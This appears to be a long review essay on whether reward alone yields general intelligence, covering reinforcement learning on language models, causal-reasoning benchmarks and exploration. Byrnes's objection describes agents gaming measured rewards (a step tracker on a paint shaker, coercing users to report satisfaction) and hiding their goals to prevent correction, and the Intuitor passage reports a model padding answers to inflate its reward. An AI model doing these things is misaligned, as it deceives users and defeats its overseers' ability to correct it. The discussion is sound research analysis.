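Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can learn from other signals on the way to its reward. After one success, the robot can learn that a boiling kettle tends to come before the reward. It can then treat this as a good sign, work out what leads to it, and so on back to the beginning. This helps only after the first cup. Before then, the robot can learn to predict what its actions will do and can learn from watching its owner make tea.

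*Experience Is More Than Reward* makes a related objection to Sutton and Silver's later work. It accepts that agents should learn from what actually happens, but argues that an account centred on reward leaves out learning from others through language, which is one of the main ways people learn. The 2021 paper treats what other people say as part of the agent's observations, and uses reward to explain why the agent would learn to understand it. On this reading, the agent tries to maximise only reward, but most of the information it learns from may come from other sources.

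### Goals that one number cannot express

Sutton's reward hypothesis is the separate claim that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward received over time. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some goals cannot be expressed this way if the reward may depend only on the current state and action.

A small example shows why. The owner wants the robot to pass people on the same side everywhere, and doesn't mind which side. The robot passes people equally often in the hall and the kitchen. Let $h_L$ and $h_R$ be the rewards for passing on the left and right in the hall, and $k_L$ and $k_R$ the rewards in the kitchen. Whatever their values,

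$$(h_L + k_L) + (h_R + k_R) = (h_L + k_R) + (h_R + k_L)$$

The left side adds the scores of the two policies the owner accepts, and the right side adds the scores of the two the owner rejects. If both accepted policies scored higher than both rejected ones, the left side would be larger, which is impossible. The problem disappears if the reward can also depend on which side the robot used last. Silver and colleagues allow this because they let the reward, like the rest of the environment, depend on everything that has happened so far.

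Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals a reward can express. For a reward to express a person's goals, their preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and one about time. The standard axioms require that the person can compare any two prospects, never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, keeps the same preference between two prospects when each is combined with the same chance of a third, and treats no outcome as so important that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. The fifth axiom requires that adding the same event before two possible futures can change only how strongly the person prefers one to the other.

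An owner's preferences break the last of the standard axioms if no amount of tidiness would justify even a tiny increase in risk to a child. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) argues that agents should keep such objectives separate instead of adding them up. But an owner who held this preference strictly should want the robot to spend every minute reducing tiny risks, because tidiness would matter only when choosing between equally safe options. Most people probably mean something closer to a large but finite penalty for risk.

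These results limit which goals a designer can specify with a simple reward. They don't refute the 2021 hypothesis, which Silver and colleagues explicitly distinguish from the reward hypothesis. The 2021 hypothesis requires only that pursuing one suitable reward produces general intelligence, even if no reward can express some other goals.

### What could emerge and what training finds

A high-reward policy may exist without any learning algorithm finding it. Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful learners in complex environments will find such policies in practice. They do not guarantee how much experience this would take, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. The lack of a guarantee matters more under Chollet's definition of general intelligence than under Legg and Hutter's.

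Animals are weaker evidence for the conjecture than they first appear, because none of them shows what hunger and trial and error could achieve from nothing in a single life. Silver and colleagues point out that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn. Evolution gave the gazelle the knowledge it needs to do this, and gave the squirrel its eyes, paws and instincts.

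### Streams of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, apply the argument to AI research after language models had come to dominate it. They acknowledge that these models have a breadth that earlier reward-trained systems lacked. But they think that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond what people know, and that useful human data is running out. They propose that agents produce their own data by acting.

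Such an agent would have one continuous stream of experience instead of many short conversations. A health assistant might track someone's sleep and activity for months, notice which advice helped and change its approach. It could also accept worse results one week to get better results over the year, since its reward would depend on long-term success.

The reward would come from the measured consequences of the agent's actions, which Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward. For a cake recipe, that could be a report from someone who ate the cake rather than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Companies often train language models on the judgement of a person who reads an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton object that an agent trained this way can't discover ideas its raters undervalue.

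World models are central to this plan. Before recommending a gym, the health assistant would predict how the user's heart rate, sleep and replies might change, along with its own reward. It could then plan "in terms of its own actions and their causal effect upon the world", and correct its world model whenever a prediction failed. Silver and Sutton add that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that people moved past such ideas by experimenting. They therefore agree with much of premise 2, that general competence requires causal knowledge, but disagree with premise 3 because they expect reward to supply the motive for experimenting.

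### Who sets the reward

A pebble collector could become very capable without caring about anything its owner wants. Silver and Sutton propose a reward that adapts to the user. In its simplest form, it would be

$$r_t = \sum_i \theta_i\, x_{i,t}$$

where each $x_{i,t}$ is a measurement at time $t$, such as heart rate, hours of sleep or steps walked, and $\theta_i$ is its weight. (They suggest a neural network, which could combine the measurements in more complicated ways.) The agent learns to maximise $r_t$, while the user's satisfaction gradually adjusts the weights. If the assistant makes someone walk so much that they are miserable, the weight on steps goes down.

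Steven Byrnes, who made a similar objection to LeCun's design, replies in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that reinforcement learning could produce extremely capable agents, but not that this plan would make them do what users want. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for user satisfaction could force the user to report being satisfied. Changing the weights doesn't help if every setting rewards some such trick.

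Engineers can usually switch off a misbehaving agent, correct the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it, perhaps by hiding what it wants. Silver and Sutton reply that people could often correct a bad reward step by step before it did serious harm, but concede that this is not guaranteed. They assume that correction remains possible, which Byrnes disputes for agents that can plan this well.

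Byrnes supports his claim that every available setting would be dangerous with examples, not a proof. The examples do show that grounding a reward in measurements doesn't make it safe, because measurements can be manipulated too. He thinks that safety here, as in LeCun's design, depends on a built-in value that nobody yet knows how to write, namely a reward that makes kindness good in itself. His objection doesn't weaken the claim about intelligence, because an agent has to understand quite well how a fitness tracker works to think of using the paint shaker.

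### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left Google DeepMind to build such agents at Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, and four of its six new "cofounders" came from DeepMind (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026). By June it had chosen Google Cloud to supply the computing power for its planned "superlearners" (Adshead, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, 2026).

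Ineffable Intelligence had no product as of September 2026, according to *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026). Press reports on the company that year covered its money, staff and computers but no research results, so it had added little public evidence for or against its founder's theory.

Constantin says Silver's plan is for agents to act inside simulated worlds and discover things no human has written down. Sutton is more doubtful about simulation. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* presents Oak Lab, the company Sutton founded with his former student Khurram Javed. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations from its own experience. They call synthetic data "a big mistake".

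Results with language models count against a strict version of that view. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Ding, 2026) describes a language model trained on more than ten million recorded interactions to predict how digital environments respond to an agent's actions. Using it as a simulator for reinforcement learning improved agents more than training in real environments alone. However, the simulator had itself learned from real interactions, and it covered seven kinds of environment, a much smaller world than the one Sutton has in mind.

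### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Language models are the largest test so far of what reward can add to pretraining. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer, so the reward needs no human judge. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people. It generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking program, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

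They also cite *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek took a pretrained model and rewarded it for correct answers and for following a required format, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. The model's accuracy on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

In one training step, the model writes several answers to the same question and a program marks each one 1 or 0. The algorithm then compares each mark $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

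$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the two right ones. If all eight are wrong, every mark equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

So the problem of rare rewards remains, but pretraining makes it manageable. A robot that chose at random needed about a trillion attempts to make tea. If pretraining lets it make each of the 20 choices correctly 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 87 attempts. Silver and Sutton recognise that strong prior knowledge from human data has reduced the need for exploration.

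Researchers disagree about how much training with reward adds to what a language model can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more problems. This suggests that training had mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already produce. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained for much longer and found tasks that the trained model solved but the original failed on every attempt. Reward can therefore lead to new abilities in a language model, but they may not appear after short training.

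Most professional work has no answer that a program can check. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks such as legal chronologies and investment memos. The trained model improved on all six of the company's chosen benchmarks, by 4.1 points on average. But the company says that a defensible reward for open-ended work must be shaped for each task. The method thus extends beyond mathematics, but it requires more human design and so differs considerably from learning from one simple reward in a rich world.

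### A model that marks its own work

If outside marks are expensive, a model could use its own confidence. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, call their method Intuitor. It keeps the training step above but replaces the mark with

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of words in the answer, $p_i$ is the model's probability distribution for the $i$th word and $U$ gives every word in its vocabulary the same probability. (Strictly, the units are word fragments.) $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. The reward is zero if the model has no idea what comes next and grows as it becomes more certain.

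They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, once with correct answers and once with its own confidence.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Own confidence | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Rewarding the model's confidence worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers on mathematics, and better on programming, which the model had not been trained on. But the reward had to come from the current version of the model. When a fixed earlier copy measured confidence, the model learned to raise its score by adding a second problem that it had already solved.

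Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Lunch* that such gains don't last. They tested several rewards based on a model's own certainty. Pretrained models improved at first, sometimes as much as with checked answers, but with more training they ended up worse than when they started. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little.

Some of the early improvement may have little to do with confidence. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave another Qwen model random rewards, and its score on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Models from other families often gained nothing from random rewards. Training seems to have brought out habits the Qwen model already had, so a good result with a Qwen model is weak evidence that a reward is informative.

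Intuitor's reward is intrinsic, since it measures the model's own state, but it is close to the opposite of curiosity. A curious agent looks for situations where it is uncertain, while Intuitor makes a model more certain without giving it new information about the world. A model that is 60% sure that the fan drives the lamp could become 99% sure without anyone flipping a switch to test it.

Absolute Zero is nearer to curiosity. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model invent programming problems and also solve them. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing, and a computer runs the code to check the answer. The model's reward for solving is 1 or 0. For inventing a problem that it solves a fraction $s$ of the time, its reward is

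$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

This favours problems that are hard but not impossible. A model with 7 billion parameters, given no problems written by people in this stage of training, improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics.

The rule for inventing problems is an easily computed substitute for learning progress, but like prediction error, it can reward problems that teach the model nothing. A problem that the model can only guess, and gets right one time in eight, produces a reward of 0.875 each time even if the model never improves. But the computer's check can prove a confident model wrong, which gives Absolute Zero information that Intuitor lacks. Engineers chose both the check and the rule, so the system combines an external standard with a drive to find useful practice.

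The startup Induction Labs went further in this direction by training a model on its own exploration of a computer terminal. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a held-out terminal benchmark in November 2026. The method produced up to five times more diverse states, and this stage of training used no human-supervised data. The result suggests that exploration can still teach a language model something useful after pretraining, at least when the environment supplies the answers. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was no longer OpenAI's newest model, and a terminal is convenient to explore because it responds to every command immediately.

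### Whether reward can produce curiosity

Suppose a squirrel knows a tree that yields 5 nuts a day and notices an unfamiliar one. One unfamiliar tree in five yields 10 nuts a day, and the rest yield none. The squirrel can visit one tree a day and has $N$ days until winter. If it stays with the old tree, it collects $5N$ nuts. If it tries the new tree once and then keeps to the better of the two, it can expect

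$$0.2 \times 10N + 0.8 \times 5(N-1) = 6N - 4$$

A squirrel that explores gets 14 nuts instead of 15 if it has three days left, but 176 instead of 150 if it has 30. A hungry squirrel with enough time therefore has a reason to explore even if it has no interest in novelty for its own sake.

To act on this, the squirrel or its ancestors must have learned that one unfamiliar tree in five is worth visiting. An agent that has only ever used one tree doesn't know this, but a built-in bonus for novelty can make up for that. Silver and colleagues allow for such a bonus in a footnote, which says that an agent's internal reward may differ from its designer's goal and still serve that goal. They cite the work by Singh, a co-author of both papers, in which the best reward for finding worms put far more weight on novelty than on eating. Silver and Sutton also suggest in a footnote that an agent could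 satisfy its user by constructing an intrinsic reward.

Curiosity is therefore compatible with the view that reward explains intelligence. A reward-driven agent can learn to be curious because curiosity increases its reward, or evolution or an engineer can build curiosity in because learning it would take too long. Exploring and earning external reward do compete for an agent's time, so a robot with too large a curiosity bonus will neglect its task.

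Curiosity that comes from reward also stops where the expected reward stops. A robot that will only ever make tea has no reason to test the other two switches. If its reward instead depends on years of unpredictable requests, testing those switches is worthwhile, for the same reason that 30 days are enough to justify trying a new tree. This is the best argument for Silver and Sutton's long streams of experience, and another reason why premise 3 fails as a claim about what is possible. In practice, there is still little evidence that reward alone will produce such broad curiosity. Absolute Zero needed a rule for which problems to prefer, and AlphaProof and DeepSeek's model started from what people had already written.

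## What pretrained models know about cause and effect

AlphaProof and DeepSeek's model started from what people had written, so their success depends partly on what can be learned from such records. Premise 4 implies that a system trained only on recorded data lacks either causal knowledge or the drive to acquire it. Language models are a good test of the claim about causal knowledge because they are trained on an enormous number of causal statements and, at least at first, take no actions themselves.

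### Parrots and libraries

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models cannot be causal and merely recite causal knowledge from their training data. For example, someone could learn that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places and working it out from the data, or by reading it on Wikipedia. They think only the first route amounts to understanding. Learning from text also passes on any mistakes in the text, which would explain why the models are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

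They also saw that text offers a way around the limit in Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem, which says that observing a system generally doesn't determine what interventions would do. An encyclopedia records what people have concluded about mountains rather than temperatures measured on them, and those conclusions can include causal facts. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact was in its training data.

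This is a larger concession than the word "parrot" suggests, because by their own definition a model is causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional answer, wherever the answer came from. Text can also teach more than finished conclusions. Zhu notes that next-word prediction can train several abilities at once, depending on what is given and what is missing. Libraries contain a huge number of reports like "The lights were out, so she reset the breaker, and they came back on." Predicting the ending means predicting the result of an action, while predicting the middle from the rest means working out which action produced a result, or which action a sensible person would choose.

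Training texts also contain warnings about misleading correlations. In Lange's example, students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. More grades alone would never show whether working less helps, but many teachers have written about why it doesn't.

If the conjecture is right, language models should fail at causal questions whose answers nobody has written down.

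### Recalling causes and inferring new ones

Early successes mostly involved recall. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models only the names of two variables and asked which one affects the other. Their best method was right 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than earlier algorithms, which worked from measurements. This could give a scientist a first guess, but it doesn't show that a model could discover a cause nobody knew about.

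*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a benchmark that labels variables A, B, C and so on instead of giving them meaningful names. Each question describes a closed system of two to six variables with no hidden causes, lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, and then states a causal claim. The claim counts as valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the list.

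Suppose A and B are independent but each is correlated with C. The only graph that fits has A and B both causing C, just as a kettle and a toaster can blow the same fuse, so "A directly causes C" is valid. If the system contains only two correlated variables, A and B, either could cause the other, so "A directly causes B" is invalid. Most people would need pencil and paper to solve a problem with six variables.

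About 85% of the claims in the test set are invalid, so a model that always answered no would look accurate. Researchers therefore use the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's yes answers that are right with the share of valid claims it identifies. The table combines results from Jin and colleagues' benchmark with results from *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) and *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026).

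| Model | Help given | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 20 |
| GPT-4 | None | 29 |
| o3-mini | Instructions for a standard method | 66 |
| o3-mini | The same method in four separate steps | 84 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Instructions for a standard method | 85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Must write out the graph first | 89 |

The gain from GPT-4 to o3-mini is partly due to the instructions, which explain how to build a causal graph from a list of correlations. The later models still had to carry out this method without a separate program to solve the puzzle.

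A version of GPT-3 trained on Corr2Cause questions scored 86 when the variables had familiar names, but only 47 when they were renamed. With Sun and colleagues' method, the open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 86 on the ordinary questions and 83 with renamed variables, without special training. The researchers also hid the original puzzle and replaced the model's graph with one that implied the opposite answer. The model switched to the new answer in 90% of cases, so it was taking its answer from the graph.

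These results are evidence against the strict form of the conjecture. Although the method was in both the training data and the prompt, a model that applies it to an unfamiliar puzzle is doing more than reciting. However, Corr2Cause has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on some of its questions.

### A test that models can pass without causal reasoning

CLadder, a popular benchmark released in 2023, generates new questions by computer for all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy, which should prevent models from memorising the answers. Current models regularly score above 90%, but *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) shows that these scores are very weak evidence of causal reasoning.

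Many of CLadder's questions about interventions can be answered by comparing how often the outcome occurs with and without the supposed cause. This shortcut would fail in the flat with the hidden thermostat. The lamp there is on 90.5% of the time when the fan is on and 9.5% of the time when it is off, but this is because the thermostat controls both, so switching on the fan would not make the lamp more likely to be on. In CLadder, however, the shortcut almost always gives the right answer, so a model that confuses observing with intervening can still pass.

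When Clarke and colleagues deleted the causal graph and background description from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities needed to work out the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Deleting the word "hard" from "hard-working" reliably turned one of GPT-5.2's correct answers into a wrong one. A simple classifier trained on superficial features of the questions reached 87% accuracy.

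Leading models also scored about 50% on CounterBench, a similar benchmark of yes-or-no counterfactuals. This is weaker evidence than the deletions, because the models were told to give one-word answers, which may have prevented them from working through the problems. Even the deletions show only that CLadder can't distinguish reasoning from shortcuts, since a model that reasons well might still use a shortcut when one is available.

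### Fresh problems with data and tools

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is harder to pass this way. It samples a new causal system for each problem, generates data from it and has a language model write a story around it. The model being tested can write and run code, and a program marks the answers.

In one problem, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion, but the data don't include it. At best, the subsidy works as a natural experiment only for farmers whose decision it changed, so without further assumptions the data don't determine the average effect of irrigation on all farms. In such cases, a model gets credit only if it declines to answer.

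Leban and colleagues ran two exams three times each. One exam had a realistic mix of problems, and the other was designed to be hard. The table shows the pass rate on questions marked either right or wrong, such as whether the data can answer a causal question.

| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% |
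| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% |

(Safety refusals lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score on the realistic exam.)

All twelve models recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that a question could be answered from the data when it couldn't, usually because the problem contained something like the subsidy. Some models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. The models' estimates were weaker than their decisions, and every model stated margins of error that were too narrow.

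This fits a worry of Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. She thinks current AI systems lack awareness of what they do and don't know, and doubts that world models would automatically provide it (蒋, 2026, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*). GPT-6 Astra's results suggest this weakness is shrinking, although the realistic exam had only 34 questions of this kind.

Other tests from 2026, mostly of older models, had less favourable results. In *METER* (2026), people answered 91% of counterfactual questions about a text correctly, compared with 72.5% for a Qwen model trained to reason at length and 66.3% for its ordinary counterpart. In *InterveneBench* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 0.578 at designing studies of the effects of real policies. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) asked open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never spread. GPT-5.5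 scored highest, with 65 out of 100, but another OpenAI model judged it, and half of the score measured whether the answer stated its causal links clearly, not whether they were true.

### Taxi routes and detours

Giving correct answers about a place is different from having a usable map of it. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with small transformers, the type of network used in language models. They trained the networks on taxi routes through Manhattan to produce the turns between a given start and destination.

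One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with some noise and one from random walks through the streets. The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked least likely, and the network had to continue from there. The table shows how many rides still reached their destination by a legal route.

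| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The network trained on shortest routes navigated very well until something blocked its way. It had learned which turns tend to follow each other on good routes, and those routes rarely include a wrong turn followed by a recovery. In the terms of the extraction theorem, it was competent at too few goals to need an accurate map.

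The failure in this experiment came from narrow data, although people often cite the experiment as evidence that learning from records doesn't produce a world model. The random-walk network in the last row also learned only from recordings, and it coped with a detour at half of all turns. A random walker eventually takes every legal turn from every corner, so these recordings resemble a video of the owner flipping switches at random.

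A later study, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), describes a network that reached the goal on 63.6% of rides when detours were forced at three quarters of turns. Its failures often came from a weak internal record of its current position, and rides recovered when the researchers edited that record. A network can therefore take a wrong turn even if its map is good.

These networks were not trained on street maps or English text. A current language model with a code tool could load a map of Manhattan and run a route-finding program, which would handle any detour. Without such tools, current models may still have the weakness. Mitchell says that language models still often make mistakes about maps that users upload.

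### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' second experiment, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), tested whether a network that learns to predict accurately also learns the law behind what it predicts. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the next positions very accurately. They then trained it further on a few examples to predict the force on a planet, and searched for a simple formula that matched its force predictions.

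If the network had organised what it learned around Newton's law, the formula should have been close to

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its star and $r$ is the distance between them. Instead, the search returned formulas that made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems. The network apparently relied on separate rules of thumb that worked for different kinds of orbit.

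A model can predict a planet's next position from its recent ones without learning Newton's law of gravity, much as Kepler described orbits decades before Newton explained them. But a good description of ordinary orbits isn't enough to predict changes that the recorded data doesn't cover, such as the effect of a second star passing by, which Newton's law does predict.

A frontier model has been trained on text about Newton's law. It can state the law and, with a code tool, simulate the passing star, but it won't necessarily apply the law to raw numbers. Vafa and colleagues also gave several language models of the time some positions and forces and asked them to predict the remaining forces. The formulas that fitted the models' answers were wrong too. The experiment with the small network is weak evidence of what broader training can achieve, but the risk of accurate predictions without the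 right mechanism applies to large models as well.

### Video generators and the problem of seeing

Video contains a great deal of physics that people don't write down. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on simulated balls that moved steadily, collided or flew through the air. The generators were nearly perfect on new videos within the training range. They also learned to handle new combinations of familiar objects, and improved with more varied training data. They failed outside the training range, even when the researchers made them larger.

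When the generators' training videos included only slow and fast balls, with a wide gap in between, a ball that started at medium speed tended to drift towards one of the familiar speeds. When all the round objects in training were red and all the square ones blue, a blue ball could turn into a square. The generators seemed to copy the most similar case they had seen, giving colour more weight than shape, and had not learned that an undisturbed ball keeps its speed.

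In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, Motamed and colleagues (2025) tested commercial-scale generators on films of real physical experiments. They found that realistic-looking videos often got the physics wrong, and that how real a video looked had little to do with how well it followed physical laws. Both studies tested systems that companies have since replaced, so they don't show how well today's generators would do. The first study's method is still useful because it distinguishes learning a law from covering more cases.

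A predictor can also be useful without modelling physics perfectly, particularly if it learns from recordings of someone acting. Dreamer 4, which DeepMind presented in September 2025, learned a world model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of human players. By practising inside that model, it learned to mine diamonds in newly generated worlds, a task that takes thousands of actions. According to 蒋, its developer Danijar Hafner believes the same approach could enable robots to fold laundry. Minecraft is much simpler than folding laundry, but Dreamer 4 is a clear example of planning based on recorded human actions.

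Models that answer questions about images have a related weakness. In *CCRV-Bench* (2026), they identified causal structure visible in a picture fairly reliably, but were less reliable at predicting its consequences or what an intervention would change.

Some mistakes may occur in perception, before any causal reasoning. The household robot's model may correctly predict that a cup near the edge could fall, but get the edge's position wrong. The robot might fix that error by reaching out to check, but better causal reasoning wouldn't help.

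### Choosing what to find out

The results so far concern models that received all their information at the start, but an agent in an unfamiliar flat has to decide what information to gather.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied a minimal version of this problem in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). In one test, a model pressed one of five buttons each round. One button paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%, and the model didn't know which was which. The first press of the best button pays nothing 40% of the time, so a player who gives up on it too soon may never find out how good it is.

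Most combinations of model and prompt failed, often because the model settled on one button early and stopped trying the others. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when the prompt included a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of each button's past results. Without the summary, the model had to calculate each button's average from a long list of rounds. Part of the failure was therefore in bookkeeping, which a harness, the software that manages a model's notes and tools, can now handle.

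By 2025, models trained to reason at length did better at a more open task. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan and colleagues tested people and language models on a game in which players combine elements to create new ones. Most language models discovered less than people did, but OpenAI's o1 discovered more. The ordinary models mainly chose combinations they were uncertain about, while people also favoured elements that were likely to open up further combinations, a form of empowerment. However, both people and models were told to discover as many elements as possible, so the results measure skill at exploring rather than an inner drive to explore.

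### WorldLLM

Engineers can also add curiosity. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) used it to improve a small language model's predictions about a text-based game. In the game, pouring water on a seed makes a plant. A small baby herbivore needs one plant to grow, and a large one needs two.

The system has three parts. A language model predicts what will happen after each action, using a list of written hypotheses in its prompt. A second language model reads the latest results and proposes changes to the hypotheses, and the system tends to keep changes that make those results more predictable. A small network acts in the game and earns a reward when the predictions are poor. The parts take turns for 400 rounds, with no task reward.

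The table shows how often the right outcome was among the model's three most likely predictions.

| How the data were collected | Growing a plant | Growing a small herbivore | Growing a large herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data or hypotheses | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random actions | 18% | 0% | 4% |
| Curiosity (prediction error) | 74% | 2% | 29% |
| Curiosity (learning progress) | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Hand-written curriculum | 85% | 60% | 54% |

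Curiosity based on prediction error helped a lot, although a curriculum written by someone who already knew the rules did better. Curiosity based on changes in the quality of the predictions mostly led the agent to walk around. This is the opposite of what the noisy-television problem would suggest. The game had no such distraction, and its important events had the longest and least predictable descriptions, which favored rewarding prediction error.

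When Levy and colleagues described the same game in different words, the accuracy of predictions based on the hypotheses fell to 0% for all three kinds of growth. One likely reason is that many of the hypotheses quoted particular examples instead of stating general rules. The language model made perfect predictions with the original wording when it was trained directly on the curious agent's data, and it still predicted the large herbivore's growth correctly 67% of the time with the new wording.

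The curiosity-driven network also needed 1.44 million training actions, 3,600 per round, to discover rules that a person could write down in a few lines. The language model was a small one from 2024, and Levy and colleagues suggest also using a language model to choose the actions. Even so, WorldLLM shows that curiosity and pretraining can be combined, with curiosity-driven exploration supplying observations that the model's training text did not.

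### Which part of premise 4 still holds

Systems trained on records can no longer be said, in general, to lack causal knowledge. The best language models can recall known causes, work out new ones from abstract lists of correlations and usually recognise when data cannot settle a causal question. All the models that did well had further training after pretraining, and in *CausalDS* they could run code, so their success doesn't show that prediction alone is enough. GPT-4 scored close to chance on Corr2Cause, and results for the two Qwen models in *METER* suggest that training to reason helps most with counterfactuals. But premise 4 is about whether the rival approaches fall short, and companies already combine pretraining with reward and tools.

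The premise holds better for systems trained on narrow recordings. A network that has seen only efficient taxi rides or undisturbed orbits can predict them almost perfectly yet fail when something changes. Recordings of varied actions would help much more than additional recordings of the same kind.

It also holds for facts that no record contains, such as which of three unmarked switches turns on the kettle. A model that controls a robot can try the switches when the owner asks for tea. It may have learned how to run such a test from text, much as Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned by imitation.

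A model trained only to predict has, by definition, no motive of its own to explore when no task requires it. Its training never rewarded it for finding anything out. It may write like a curious person if the preceding text calls for one, and that could be enough to produce useful experiments. But whether it explores then depends on the prompt, and nearly all the tests above specified what the model was supposed to find out.

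## Games without instructions as a test of the approaches

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. The player sees a coloured grid and has a few controls, but has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists four abilities that the games require: exploring, modelling, setting goals, and planning. Setting goals means that an agent has to decide what to aim for "based on its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues".

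That is close to the conclusion of the argument with four premises, so the games are a good place to test it. They also rule out an easy way around premise 1, which is strongest for facts that nobody has recorded, such as the rules of a new game. Even a model that has read the whole internet may have to press a key to learn what the key does.

### The games and the score

The grid has 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns. The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so the player can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. Each game combines several rules, and later levels build on what earlier ones taught. The designers checked that a million steps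 of random play could not beat any level after the first.

Ten members of the public tried each game. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones used to test companies' models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The private games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

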